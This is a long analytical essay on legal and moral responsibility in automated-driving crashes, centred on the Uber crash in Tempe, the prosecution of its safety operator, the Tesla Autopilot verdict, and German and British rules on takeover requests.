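The cabin camera in Tempe provided the evidence about the operator's gaze, but her phone was outside its view, so investigators also relied on phone records. In the road-facing video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the recording, so anyone judging the operator by that video alone would underestimate how much she could have seen.

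Continuous cabin video is also intrusive, especially in a private car. A car could store only the result of its gaze check, such as "eyes on road" at the time of a request. This would reveal much less about the driver, but an investigator could not check whether the software had judged the gaze correctly. A short clip around each request would allow that check, but it would still miss longer patterns of behavior. For example, 7 seconds of video before the Tempe crash would have shown the operator's last look down, but not the 22 others in the preceding three minutes.

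The record can be more accurate and less personal when the human is a remote agent. The agent sees the street only through a screen, so a copy of the display shows what the agent could see, including any blurred or frozen picture, without recording the agent's face. In Austin, such a copy would show whether the stop arms were visible when the agent answered "No", although it might also show the children waiting for the bus.

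## Who was held responsible when no handover was offered

Uber's stored data show that the car never asked its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, about the object ahead. But she is the only person convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death. The crash led to four separate processes, each about a different question.

| Process | Question at issue | Result for Vasquez | Result for Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
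| Civil settlement, 2018 | What Uber would pay the family | None | Private terms, no trial |
| Yavapai County Attorney's review, 2019 | Whether to bring criminal charges | Returned to another office for review | No charge |
| NTSB investigation, 2018–2019 | What caused the crash and how to prevent others | Her failure to monitor was the probable cause | Three failings contributed |
| Maricopa County prosecution, 2020–2023 | Whether Vasquez committed a crime | Guilty plea, three years' probation | Not a defendant |

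### The NTSB's probable and contributing causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

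Uber's test division had no safety plan or safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that role. Uber banned operators from using phones, but the ban was one item in a larger policy booklet, and operators did not sign for it individually.

Arizona did not require an application to test automated cars. From March 2018, developers had to file a written statement about safety and insurance if their cars had nobody inside. Uber did not have to file one because it put an operator, such as Vasquez, in each car. The state did not check how Uber kept its operators attentive.

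To assess the operator's part in the crash, the NTSB worked out what an attentive driver could have done. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg as it was finishing a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the lane to its left. A driver who began full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time. A driver who noticed Herzberg as early as the car did would have had 3.5 seconds to begin braking. The NTSB rounded this range to between 2 and 4 seconds and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

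This conclusion is plausible, although the shorter time leaves little room for hesitation. In the manufacturers' data described earlier, drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average, but some were slower. Vasquez would also have had to notice a figure in the dark without a prompt.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion about Vasquez contradicts its own analysis. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If most people in her seat would eventually have stopped watching, Uber's decision to leave one person there with little supervision explains more of the crash than her lapse does.

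The two findings are compatible, however, because a lapse can cause a crash and still be something the employer should have foreseen. Complacency also explains wandering attention better than it explains deliberate distraction. The NTSB called Vasquez's longest look down a clear example of deliberate distraction, and her account was streaming a television programme for the entire trip.

The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent others and does not assign fault or blame. Its "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt, and the order in which it lists causes does not measure anyone's share of responsibility. News coverage can easily lose this distinction. For example, an Associated Press story in Newsday (2023) reports simply that the board found Vasquez's failure to be "the main cause".

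### Uber's settlement and the decision not to charge it

Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family two weeks after the crash, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty* (2020). So no jury in that dispute examined the software or Uber's supervision of its operators.

A civil trial might not have determined how much the missing request mattered either. An employer is ordinarily liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the family could have had a claim against Uber whether the software or Vasquez was at fault. The settlement does not show which failing Uber expected to be held liable for.

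Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Because of this conflict of interest, they passed the criminal case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which described the changing labels, the withheld braking and the rarely checked cabin videos. It is unclear from her letter how much of this she knew. Even with that evidence, prosecuting Uber might have been difficult. A criminal case against a company usually depends on what particular people acting for it knew and did, and at Uber the relevant decisions were spread among engineers and managers.

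The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had stepped aside because of its ties to Uber. Once Polk ruled out charges against the company, that conflict no longer existed, so she returned the case to the office, which then prosecuted Uber's employee.

Polk also recommended that an expert analyze the collision video, which she believed probably did not show the events accurately. The expert would determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when. Polk did not recommend a similar analysis of what the software had detected or could have reported to the operator.

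### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

A grand jury indicted Vasquez on 27 August 2020 for negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through criminal negligence. She pleaded not guilty on 15 September, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, according to Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2020).

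The new Maricopa County Attorney, Allister Adel, presented the charge as one of distracted driving. KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian* quotes her on what is expected of "a driver" behind the wheel. Vasquez was in the driver's seat, but the automated system was driving and her job was to supervise it.

Vasquez's lawyers tried to bring Uber's conduct into the case. In 2021 they filed an 83-page motion to send the charge back to the grand jury, arguing that police and a prosecutor had withheld important facts, Phoenix New Times reported. The newspaper found that the motion made a strong case that Uber's safety practices were more to blame than Vasquez. A judge denied the motion, according to ABC15.

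On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He told the judge that a crash was bound to happen eventually with no second employee in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

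In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is more serious than negligence because it involves consciously disregarding a known risk, but endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Vasquez admitted to endangering someone, and no court decided how far her inattention, rather than the software or Uber's decisions, caused Herzberg's death.

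The plea also left unresolved which phone she had been looking at. Tempe police alleged in a 318-page report that a television show streaming on her phone had distracted her (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu*). The NTSB also concluded that she had been looking at her personal phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

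On either account, she was not watching the road. But if her lawyers were right, a tool Uber used to communicate with its staff had helped distract her, and Uber would bear more of the blame. A trial could have tested both accounts against the phone records and the cabin video.

### Whether the missing request reduces her responsibility

The argument in Vasquez's favour is that Uber relied on her to prevent a collision even though its car did not give her information she needed. In the last five seconds, the software kept changing its label for the object, which was evidence that it could not identify the object, but the car did not show Vasquez these changes.

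She also had some reason to take the lack of an alert as a good sign, since the car had alerts for other problems and she had responded to one 19 minutes earlier.

A request to the operator could have been useful when the software first labelled the object "other", 5.2 seconds before impact. She had begun her last look down about 6 seconds before impact, so a sound would have interrupted it within its first second. By the NTSB's figures, she would then have had about 3.1 seconds to start braking hard. Only Uber could decide whether the car would alert her, so it seems unfair to hold her solely responsible for a hazard the car had already detected.

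*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post from the Arizona State Law Journal, notes that the car detected the pedestrian without notifying the operator, and questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. The post classes the car as Level 3, but it was a prototype of a Level 4 system whose operators had to watch the road throughout. An operator who was watching would have had a few seconds to respond. The argument would be much stronger for a Level 3 car, because a user who received no request would have had little reason to look up.

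The reply is that Vasquez had a duty to watch the road whether or not the car requested a takeover. Test cars carry safety operators because unfinished software fails in ways its engineers have not anticipated, and some of these failures occur without any sign of uncertainty from the system. An operator who waits for a request cannot protect against those failures. The job consisted mainly of watching. Vasquez had been trained and knew the system's limits, but had been streaming a show since before the crash lap began.

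This reply is convincing about Vasquez's own duty, but it does not excuse Uber. A request would have been a backup for lapses in an operator's attention, which the NTSB considered predictable. Uber had also removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's collision warning. The missing request is therefore stronger evidence that Uber was at fault than that Vasquez was not.

### Testing the idea of a responsibility gap

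Philosophers have asked whether automation can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm they cause.

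His argument might apply to the labels in Tempe. If a trained network produced them, engineers may have been unable to predict that it would label a woman with a bicycle first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. But they could expect the labels of some objects to keep changing, and they had written the rules for tracking such objects and for delaying hard braking. They could foresee the effect of these rules without predicting any particular label. Uber also had reason to expect pedestrians between junctions.

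Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that there are several responsibility gaps, with organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones.

| Gap | What is missing | In the Tempe case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Little sign of a gap: Vasquez and Uber both had duties they neglected |
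| Moral accountability | People who understand the system well enough to explain their part in its actions | Partial: Vasquez could not see the labels or know that the car was withholding its brakes |
| Public accountability | A public explanation from the officials involved | Partial: the NTSB explained the crash, but Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Clear: Uber had no safety department and rarely checked on its operators |

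The last gap arises before anyone is hurt, so punishing someone afterwards cannot close it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". This requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the need to protect a pedestrian, and that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their responsibility for it.

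Uber's arrangement met both conditions poorly. The software could respond properly to a pedestrian's movements only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers knew the rules for braking but were not in the car. Vasquez, who could brake, did not know what the software was doing. A request about the object would have given her some of the information she lacked, though she would still have had to look up and act on it.

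### Vasquez as a "moral crumple zone"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which a person receives more blame than their control over the events justifies. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human with limited control in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

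Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually with unreliable readings. They misunderstood the situation and stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on their errors, although the automation had left them little practice at manual flying and had returned control to them at a difficult moment.

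Vasquez's case resembles this in several ways. She was the human closest to the crash, and Uber relied on her to make up for known weaknesses in its software. She had no influence over the software's design, the removal of the second operator or the decision to switch off Volvo's system. Prosecutors charged her rather than the company that had made those decisions.

But Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. Flight 447's pilots were trying to deal with an emergency, whereas Vasquez was not watching for one. She could have braked or steered at any moment without waiting for the car to hand over control, and she could have put her phone away. Uber also faced consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing on 26 March 2018, and the company ended its programme in the state soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also paid a settlement and received much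 of the NTSB's criticism, though Vasquez bore the criminal blame.

The Tempe crash is better described as a misallocation of responsibility than as a gap. Both Vasquez and Uber had enough knowledge and control to have prevented the death, but only her conduct led to a conviction. That does not make her conviction unjust, since Uber's fault does not cancel hers. The misallocation is that no court decided Uber's share. Criminal courts are poorly suited to dividing fault because they decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence. A civil jury could have assigned shares, but the settlement ended that possibility.

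The strongest objection to this view is that Uber's failings may have been serious without being criminal. If so, the prosecutors reached the right result and the private settlement was the proper remedy. Without Polk's reasons or the terms of the settlement, we cannot judge whether responsibility was divided fairly.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*: a jury divides the fault

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. The crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He drove through an intersection at about 100 km/h (62 mph) while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

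Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla was to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums appear to be 33 per cent of larger totals, about $59 million and $70 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which make up 82 per cent of the $243 million award, so Tesla owes a very large sum despite its smaller share of the fault.

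As in Tempe, the driver had looked away from the road because of a phone. The jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible, even though a Level 2 driver must watch the road at all times.

The comparison with Vasquez has limits. McGee was a customer, and the plaintiffs argued that he had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. Vasquez was an employee trained in the system's limitations, so it would be harder to argue that she had been misled. The verdict does not establish that a manufacturer must ask the driver about an uncertain object.

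In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Several organisations supported Tesla in briefs, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the business groups that filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

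The attorneys general of all three states also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, so that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

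*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate defended the verdict in September. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) described Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. If the court accepts that argument, only the driver, McGee, will be held responsible.

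## Whether an acknowledgement moves responsibility to the human

Rafaela Vasquez received no request about the object ahead, so no court had to decide how such a request would have affected her responsibility. Germany and Britain have passed laws on how a takeover request affects the human's legal position. Neither law expressly covers a person who tells the car what an object is and lets it keep driving.

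### Takeover requests in Germany and Britain

In Germany, a person who activates a Level 3 system remains the driver in law, even while the car steers itself, under section 1a(4) of the Road Traffic Act (reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*). According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the driver may look away from the traffic but must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if the driver notices, or should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

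The Act does not define "without delay" in seconds. A paper from the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, explains that the driver must react without culpable hesitation, which depends on the facts of each case. The car must make the request early enough to leave the driver time to react. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the German consumer federation vzbv objected that the draft law did not define a timely request.

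An injured person in Germany can claim compensation before these questions are answered. The car's keeper is liable without fault, normally even if the automation failed, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The timing of the request matters afterwards, because the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves that he or she took proper care. The insurer may also try to recover its money from the car's maker, but the research service reports that such claims often fail because insurers have limited access to the system's data and cannot prove a specific breach.

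Part 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, provides that a "user-in-charge" commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. A user-in-charge is someone who, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. The immunity continues after a transition demand until the end of the transition period, the time allowed for taking over.

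Two further provisions preserve the user's immunity when a handover goes wrong. If the car creates a danger and then hands over control, the user stays immune for the result unless their driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. If the user never responds, the immunity continues after the period ends for any offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of a response.

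| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule governs | Mainly compensation | Criminal offences |
| While the system drives | The human is the driver but may look away | The human is immune from driving offences |
| After a takeover request | The human must take over without culpable hesitation | The immunity lasts until the transition period ends |
| Who has to prove what | The driver must prove that he or she took care | The user must prove that the period had not ended |

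The German standard may be better for a driver who is slow for a good reason, while the British one gives more certainty. By the earlier estimate, about one in 125 drivers who were reading would not have steered or braked within 10 seconds. A British user who failed to do so would lose the immunity but would not necessarily be convicted. Under the Act, the car's behaviour does not count as the user's doing if the user did not in fact cause it. The government's 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, is stricter and describes the user as responsible for the car's driving after the period ends, including the consequences of not taking over.

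### How far each regime has got

The German rules for Level 3 have applied since 2017, but they cover few cars. BMW announced in early 2026 that it would drop its Level 3 system, which worked at up to 60 km/h and cost about €6,000 extra. Mercedes-Benz had made a similar decision. A bill before the German parliament in 2026 would simplify the Act's terms for automated driving.

In Britain, the definition of the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. In its call for evidence, the government was still asking whether to set a minimum transition period, and it described the 10 seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 as an international benchmark. The draft of the newer UN regulation set no minimum and left each manufacturer to justify its own figure.

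In the United States, traffic law belongs mainly to the states. Florida treats the automated driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged. Since software cannot pay a fine or damages, a court would still have to find a person or company to hold liable. A 2017 Texas law made the system's owner the operator under traffic law. From July 2026, a 2024 California law allows police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These laws identify who is responsible for the car while the system is driving, but they do not give a human a fixed period of immunity after a takeover request. A jury in a damages case may have to decide whether the human had a fair chance to respond.

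Some makers have promised to accept liability. Håkan Samuelsson, then Volvo's chief executive, said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz made a narrower commitment for its Level 3 system, accepting responsibility for crashes caused by a fault in the system while the driver remained responsible for taking over on request. A promise of this kind does not settle the case that matters most here, in which the driver says the car's request to take over came too late.

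### When the human only names the object

Colley and colleagues, who designed ORIAS, accept that a wrong label creates a legal risk for the user, for instance if the car then drives too fast, and a safety risk if the car ignores another driver's right of way. They add that letting the car override the user's answer would also raise legal questions.

They also suggest that a user could take responsibility for letting the car into a street marked "residents only". This case is easier than most because the user knows whether he or she lives there, and the car may not. A user looking at a dark shape by the road has no such knowledge and may have a worse view of it than the car's sensors do.

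Under the British Act, a user who gives a wrong label would probably keep the immunity, because the feature is still engaged, the car has issued no transition demand, and naming a sign is unlikely to count as "controlling" the vehicle. An instruction such as "slow down" is closer to control, and a prosecutor might argue that the user was no longer just a user-in-charge.

The British test for authorising a self-driving car is a bigger problem for the maker. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs its user to say whether there is a person ahead may fail that test. A maker could still use identification requests to avoid delays, but could not rely on them to prevent a collision.

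German law is less favourable to the user, who is still the driver. The driver's listed duties do not include answering the car's questions, but a court would start by presuming fault and could treat a careless answer as fault. The questions might also count against the driver, because a court might decide that someone asked about five objects in ten minutes should have noticed that the system could not cope with the conditions. Section 63a does not require the car to store the question or the picture, so a driver who answered reasonably from a blurred image might be unable to prove that the answer was reasonable.

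These are interpretations of rules that legislators wrote for takeover requests. As a matter of fairness, the human should answer for carelessness in giving the label, and the maker for the car's decision to rely on it. In CooperationCaptcha, people choosing labels from a list got about one object in eight wrong. A maker that expects errors at that rate has to design the car to handle them safely, regardless of who gives the labels.

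### The same question put to a remote employee

A remote employee is trained and paid to answer, so it is reasonable to expect more care from them than from a passenger. But the employer chooses the question, the screen and the speed targets.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that in Germany the presumption of fault does not apply to the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle, so a claimant has to prove that the supervisor negligently broke a duty. The vehicle must send the supervisor data for judging the situation, give enough notice when it needs a decision, and refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

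The British government's starting point is that remote assistants may identify objects, but their tasks should not be safety-critical, and the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator would also remain responsible for overseeing the journey even if it hired another company, including one abroad, to do the remote work.

The condition that a task should not be safety-critical is hard to apply in advance. The agent in Austin was asked a simple recognition question, and the answer "No" became safety-critical only because of how the car used it.

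### Conditions for a fair transfer

An acknowledgement should move responsibility to the human only to the extent that they could make a real decision. A real decision requires enough time and information, the ability to act on the answer, some freedom to decline, and a safe default if no answer comes.

| | Takeover request, UN Regulation 157 | Label in ORIAS | Question in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
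| Time | Usually at least 10 s before the car begins its own stop | 4.4 s at constant speed, then 5.6 s of slowing | The car was already stationary |
| Information | Visual warning with a sound or vibration | Live picture with the object highlighted | Agent's screen not public |
| Ability to act | Steering and brakes | Label, or braking to take over | Answering the question |
| Freedom to decline | Limited by the user's duty to take over | User can take over instead | Not public |
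| If nobody answers | The car stops | The car slows and stops | Not public; the car was waiting |

A fair deadline has to give slow drivers, as well as average ones, enough time to look up, understand the scene and press a button.

The information the car gives must be good enough for the decision the human is asked to make. If the car does not pass on the information it has about an object, it should not be able to transfer responsibility for that object. "Take over" may be enough for a driver who can see a lorry across the road, but not for one who looks up at an apparently empty street when the car has detected a figure in the dark and has not shown where it is.

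A human can take on responsibility only for what they are able to control. Someone who takes the wheel can brake, steer or stop, and so becomes responsible for driving from that moment. If they only label an object for the car, they cannot correct its prediction or its braking, so they are responsible only for the label. In neither case do they become responsible for the maker's earlier decisions, such as switching off a second braking system.

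Freedom to decline is the most debatable of these conditions. A fallback-ready user has agreed in advance to drive when asked, and Level 3 would make little sense if that user could refuse every request without consequence, so the freedom has to be narrower for a takeover request. A user who is taken ill, or who cannot safely take over in the time available, must be able to let the car stop itself. The user has made no such agreement about identification requests, so "I can't tell", which is often the most accurate answer, should always be acceptable.

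This freedom is worth little without the safe default. If the car will hit the object unless the human replies, then silence and "I can't tell" are both dangerous, and the human is under pressure to guess. If the car slows down instead, an answer can only let it speed up again. This makes the human's decision more voluntary, but a wrong "harmless" then does more damage than no answer. The maker should therefore require stronger evidence before the car speeds up than before it slows down.

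### Meaningful human control

These conditions resemble the philosophical account of "meaningful human control", which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) trace the term to a 2015 call to ban offensive weapons beyond such control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two formal conditions in 2018.

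Uber's arrangement in Tempe met two conditions poorly, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to human reasons. Tracing means that the system is linked to at least one person who understands it and their own responsibility for it. That person can be a driver, an engineer or an employee in a control centre. Having someone hold the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions.

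A safe default supports tracking because the car then protects a pedestrian even when the human doesn't respond. Time, information and the ability to act support tracing because without them the person who receives the request cannot understand the situation well enough to take responsibility for it.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied both conditions to the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes. Tracking failed in all three because none of the cars braked suitably for what was in front of it. They doubted that the drivers met the tracing condition either, because research shows that people cannot monitor automation as attentively as makers and the law require. They concluded that there is a gap between the responsibility assigned to drivers and their ability to carry it. Their account of Tempe relies on early findings and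 treats the prototype as a Level 2 car, but the failure to brake for a pedestrian does not depend on that classification.

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, turns the theory into something engineers can build and measure. Suryana first interviewed experts about the human reasons that should guide a car's manoeuvres, for example when it overtakes a cyclist. He then expressed such reasons in a form software can use, and added a supervisory layer that works alongside the car's existing planner and evaluates possible paths against them.

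He also tested whether anyone can observe meaningful human control from outside. In a driving simulator, recorded behaviour captured some aspects of tracking during particular events, but tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". A control log can show that a driver pressed the acknowledgement button after 3.2 seconds and braked after 4.1, but not that the driver knew what the system was unable to do or that pressing the button meant accepting responsibility. To establish what the driver knew, an investigator would need other evidence, such as training records, the instructions the car displayed, or the driver's own account.

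One of the propositions Suryana offers for debate with the thesis is that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, it is a weakness of Level 3 that its main attraction is letting the user stop thinking about the road. A takeover request then has to restore the user's sense of responsibility as well as their control.

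### Requests that serve the maker

The main objection to letting an acknowledgement move responsibility to the human is that the maker controls the requests. It decides what triggers them, how they are worded and when they appear, and it usually holds the log. If acknowledging a request makes the human responsible, the maker has a reason to send one whenever a crash is possible, whether or not the human can help.

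The earlier rule for deciding when to ask shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, a request costs 1 unit, and human answers are wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. For everyone taken together, replacing the machine's label with the human's is worthwhile only when the machine's own risk of error is above 12.6 per cent. Now suppose that the request moves all liability to the human. The maker pays p × 1,000 if the car does not ask, where p is the machine's risk of error, and 1 if it does. Asking is cheaper for the maker whenever

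p > 1 / 1,000 = 0.1 per cent

Between 0.1 and 12.6 per cent, each request increases the expected harm but reduces what the maker pays. The maker's real cost may be below 1 unit, because the driver suffers the interruption. Frequent requests would also teach drivers to ignore the warnings, and the human would become the moral crumple zone of a system that formally asked every time.

A late request can also make the human appear responsible without giving them time to prevent a crash. Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe. Had it alerted Vasquez then, she would have had about 22 metres in which to look up, understand and stop. The alert would have done very little to improve Elaine Herzberg's chances of survival, but it could have greatly changed a prosecutor's account of the crash.

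A request can also be late through no fault of the maker. Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge* relays an example from the engineer Missy Cummings, in which the car in front changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. No sensor could have detected it earlier. So the time of a request does not by itself show whether the maker delayed it.

### Systems that switched off just before impact

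In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In such cases, a log that recorded only who was in control at the moment of collision would have listed the human.

The finding does not show that Tesla designed the system to escape blame, and NHTSA did not claim that it did. The driver is responsible throughout when using a Level 2 system like Autopilot, so switching off would have given the company little legal advantage. Drivers also switch such systems off by braking or steering in alarm. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, most drivers who braked or steered during a takeover had started before the assistance switched off. Vasquez also ended automated driving by turning the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

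Whatever the cause, a switch-off in the last second is almost no evidence of who could have prevented the crash. NHTSA allows for this in its crash-reporting rules, which since 2021 have covered crashes where the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The British Act does so by protecting a user who receives control too late. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a Level 3 system to keep driving during the transition demand, so a maker whose system simply switched off would be breaking the rule.

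### What the record can expose

A time-stamped record can be used to show that a request came too late, as well as that a driver was negligent. If the log shows a request 1.2 seconds before impact, few courts would expect a distracted driver to have responded. If it shows a clear request 12 seconds before impact, but the driver did not respond and the car did not make a safe stop, the log counts against both the driver and the maker. A maker that sends requests to protect itself therefore also creates evidence of when it sent them.

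This reply works for late requests, provided that the log contains more than the law now requires. An investigator has to know when the car first detected the object and when its uncertainty passed the limit to tell a sudden obstacle from a delayed warning. The clock also has to be more accurate than Regulation 157 requires.

Frequent requests are harder to expose, because each one may look proper, giving the driver 10 seconds, naming an object and receiving a prompt answer. The abuse shows only when somebody counts thousands of requests and finds, for example, that nine in ten were needless. An individual driver has no access to those figures, but a regulator could obtain them and compare different makers' rates on similar roads.

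Whether an acknowledgement moves responsibility also depends on who has to produce the record. A British user who says that the car never issued a demand, or that the transition period was still running, must prove it, and a German driver must rebut a presumption of fault. Both may need data from the car's maker, which has an interest in showing the opposite. It would be fairer if the maker had to prove that a request met the conditions for a transfer before it could rely on the human's acknowledgement. The maker chose when the request would be made and designed the log, so it is in the best position to supply that proof. If the log is missing or not detailed enough to settle the question, responsibility should stay where it was before the request.
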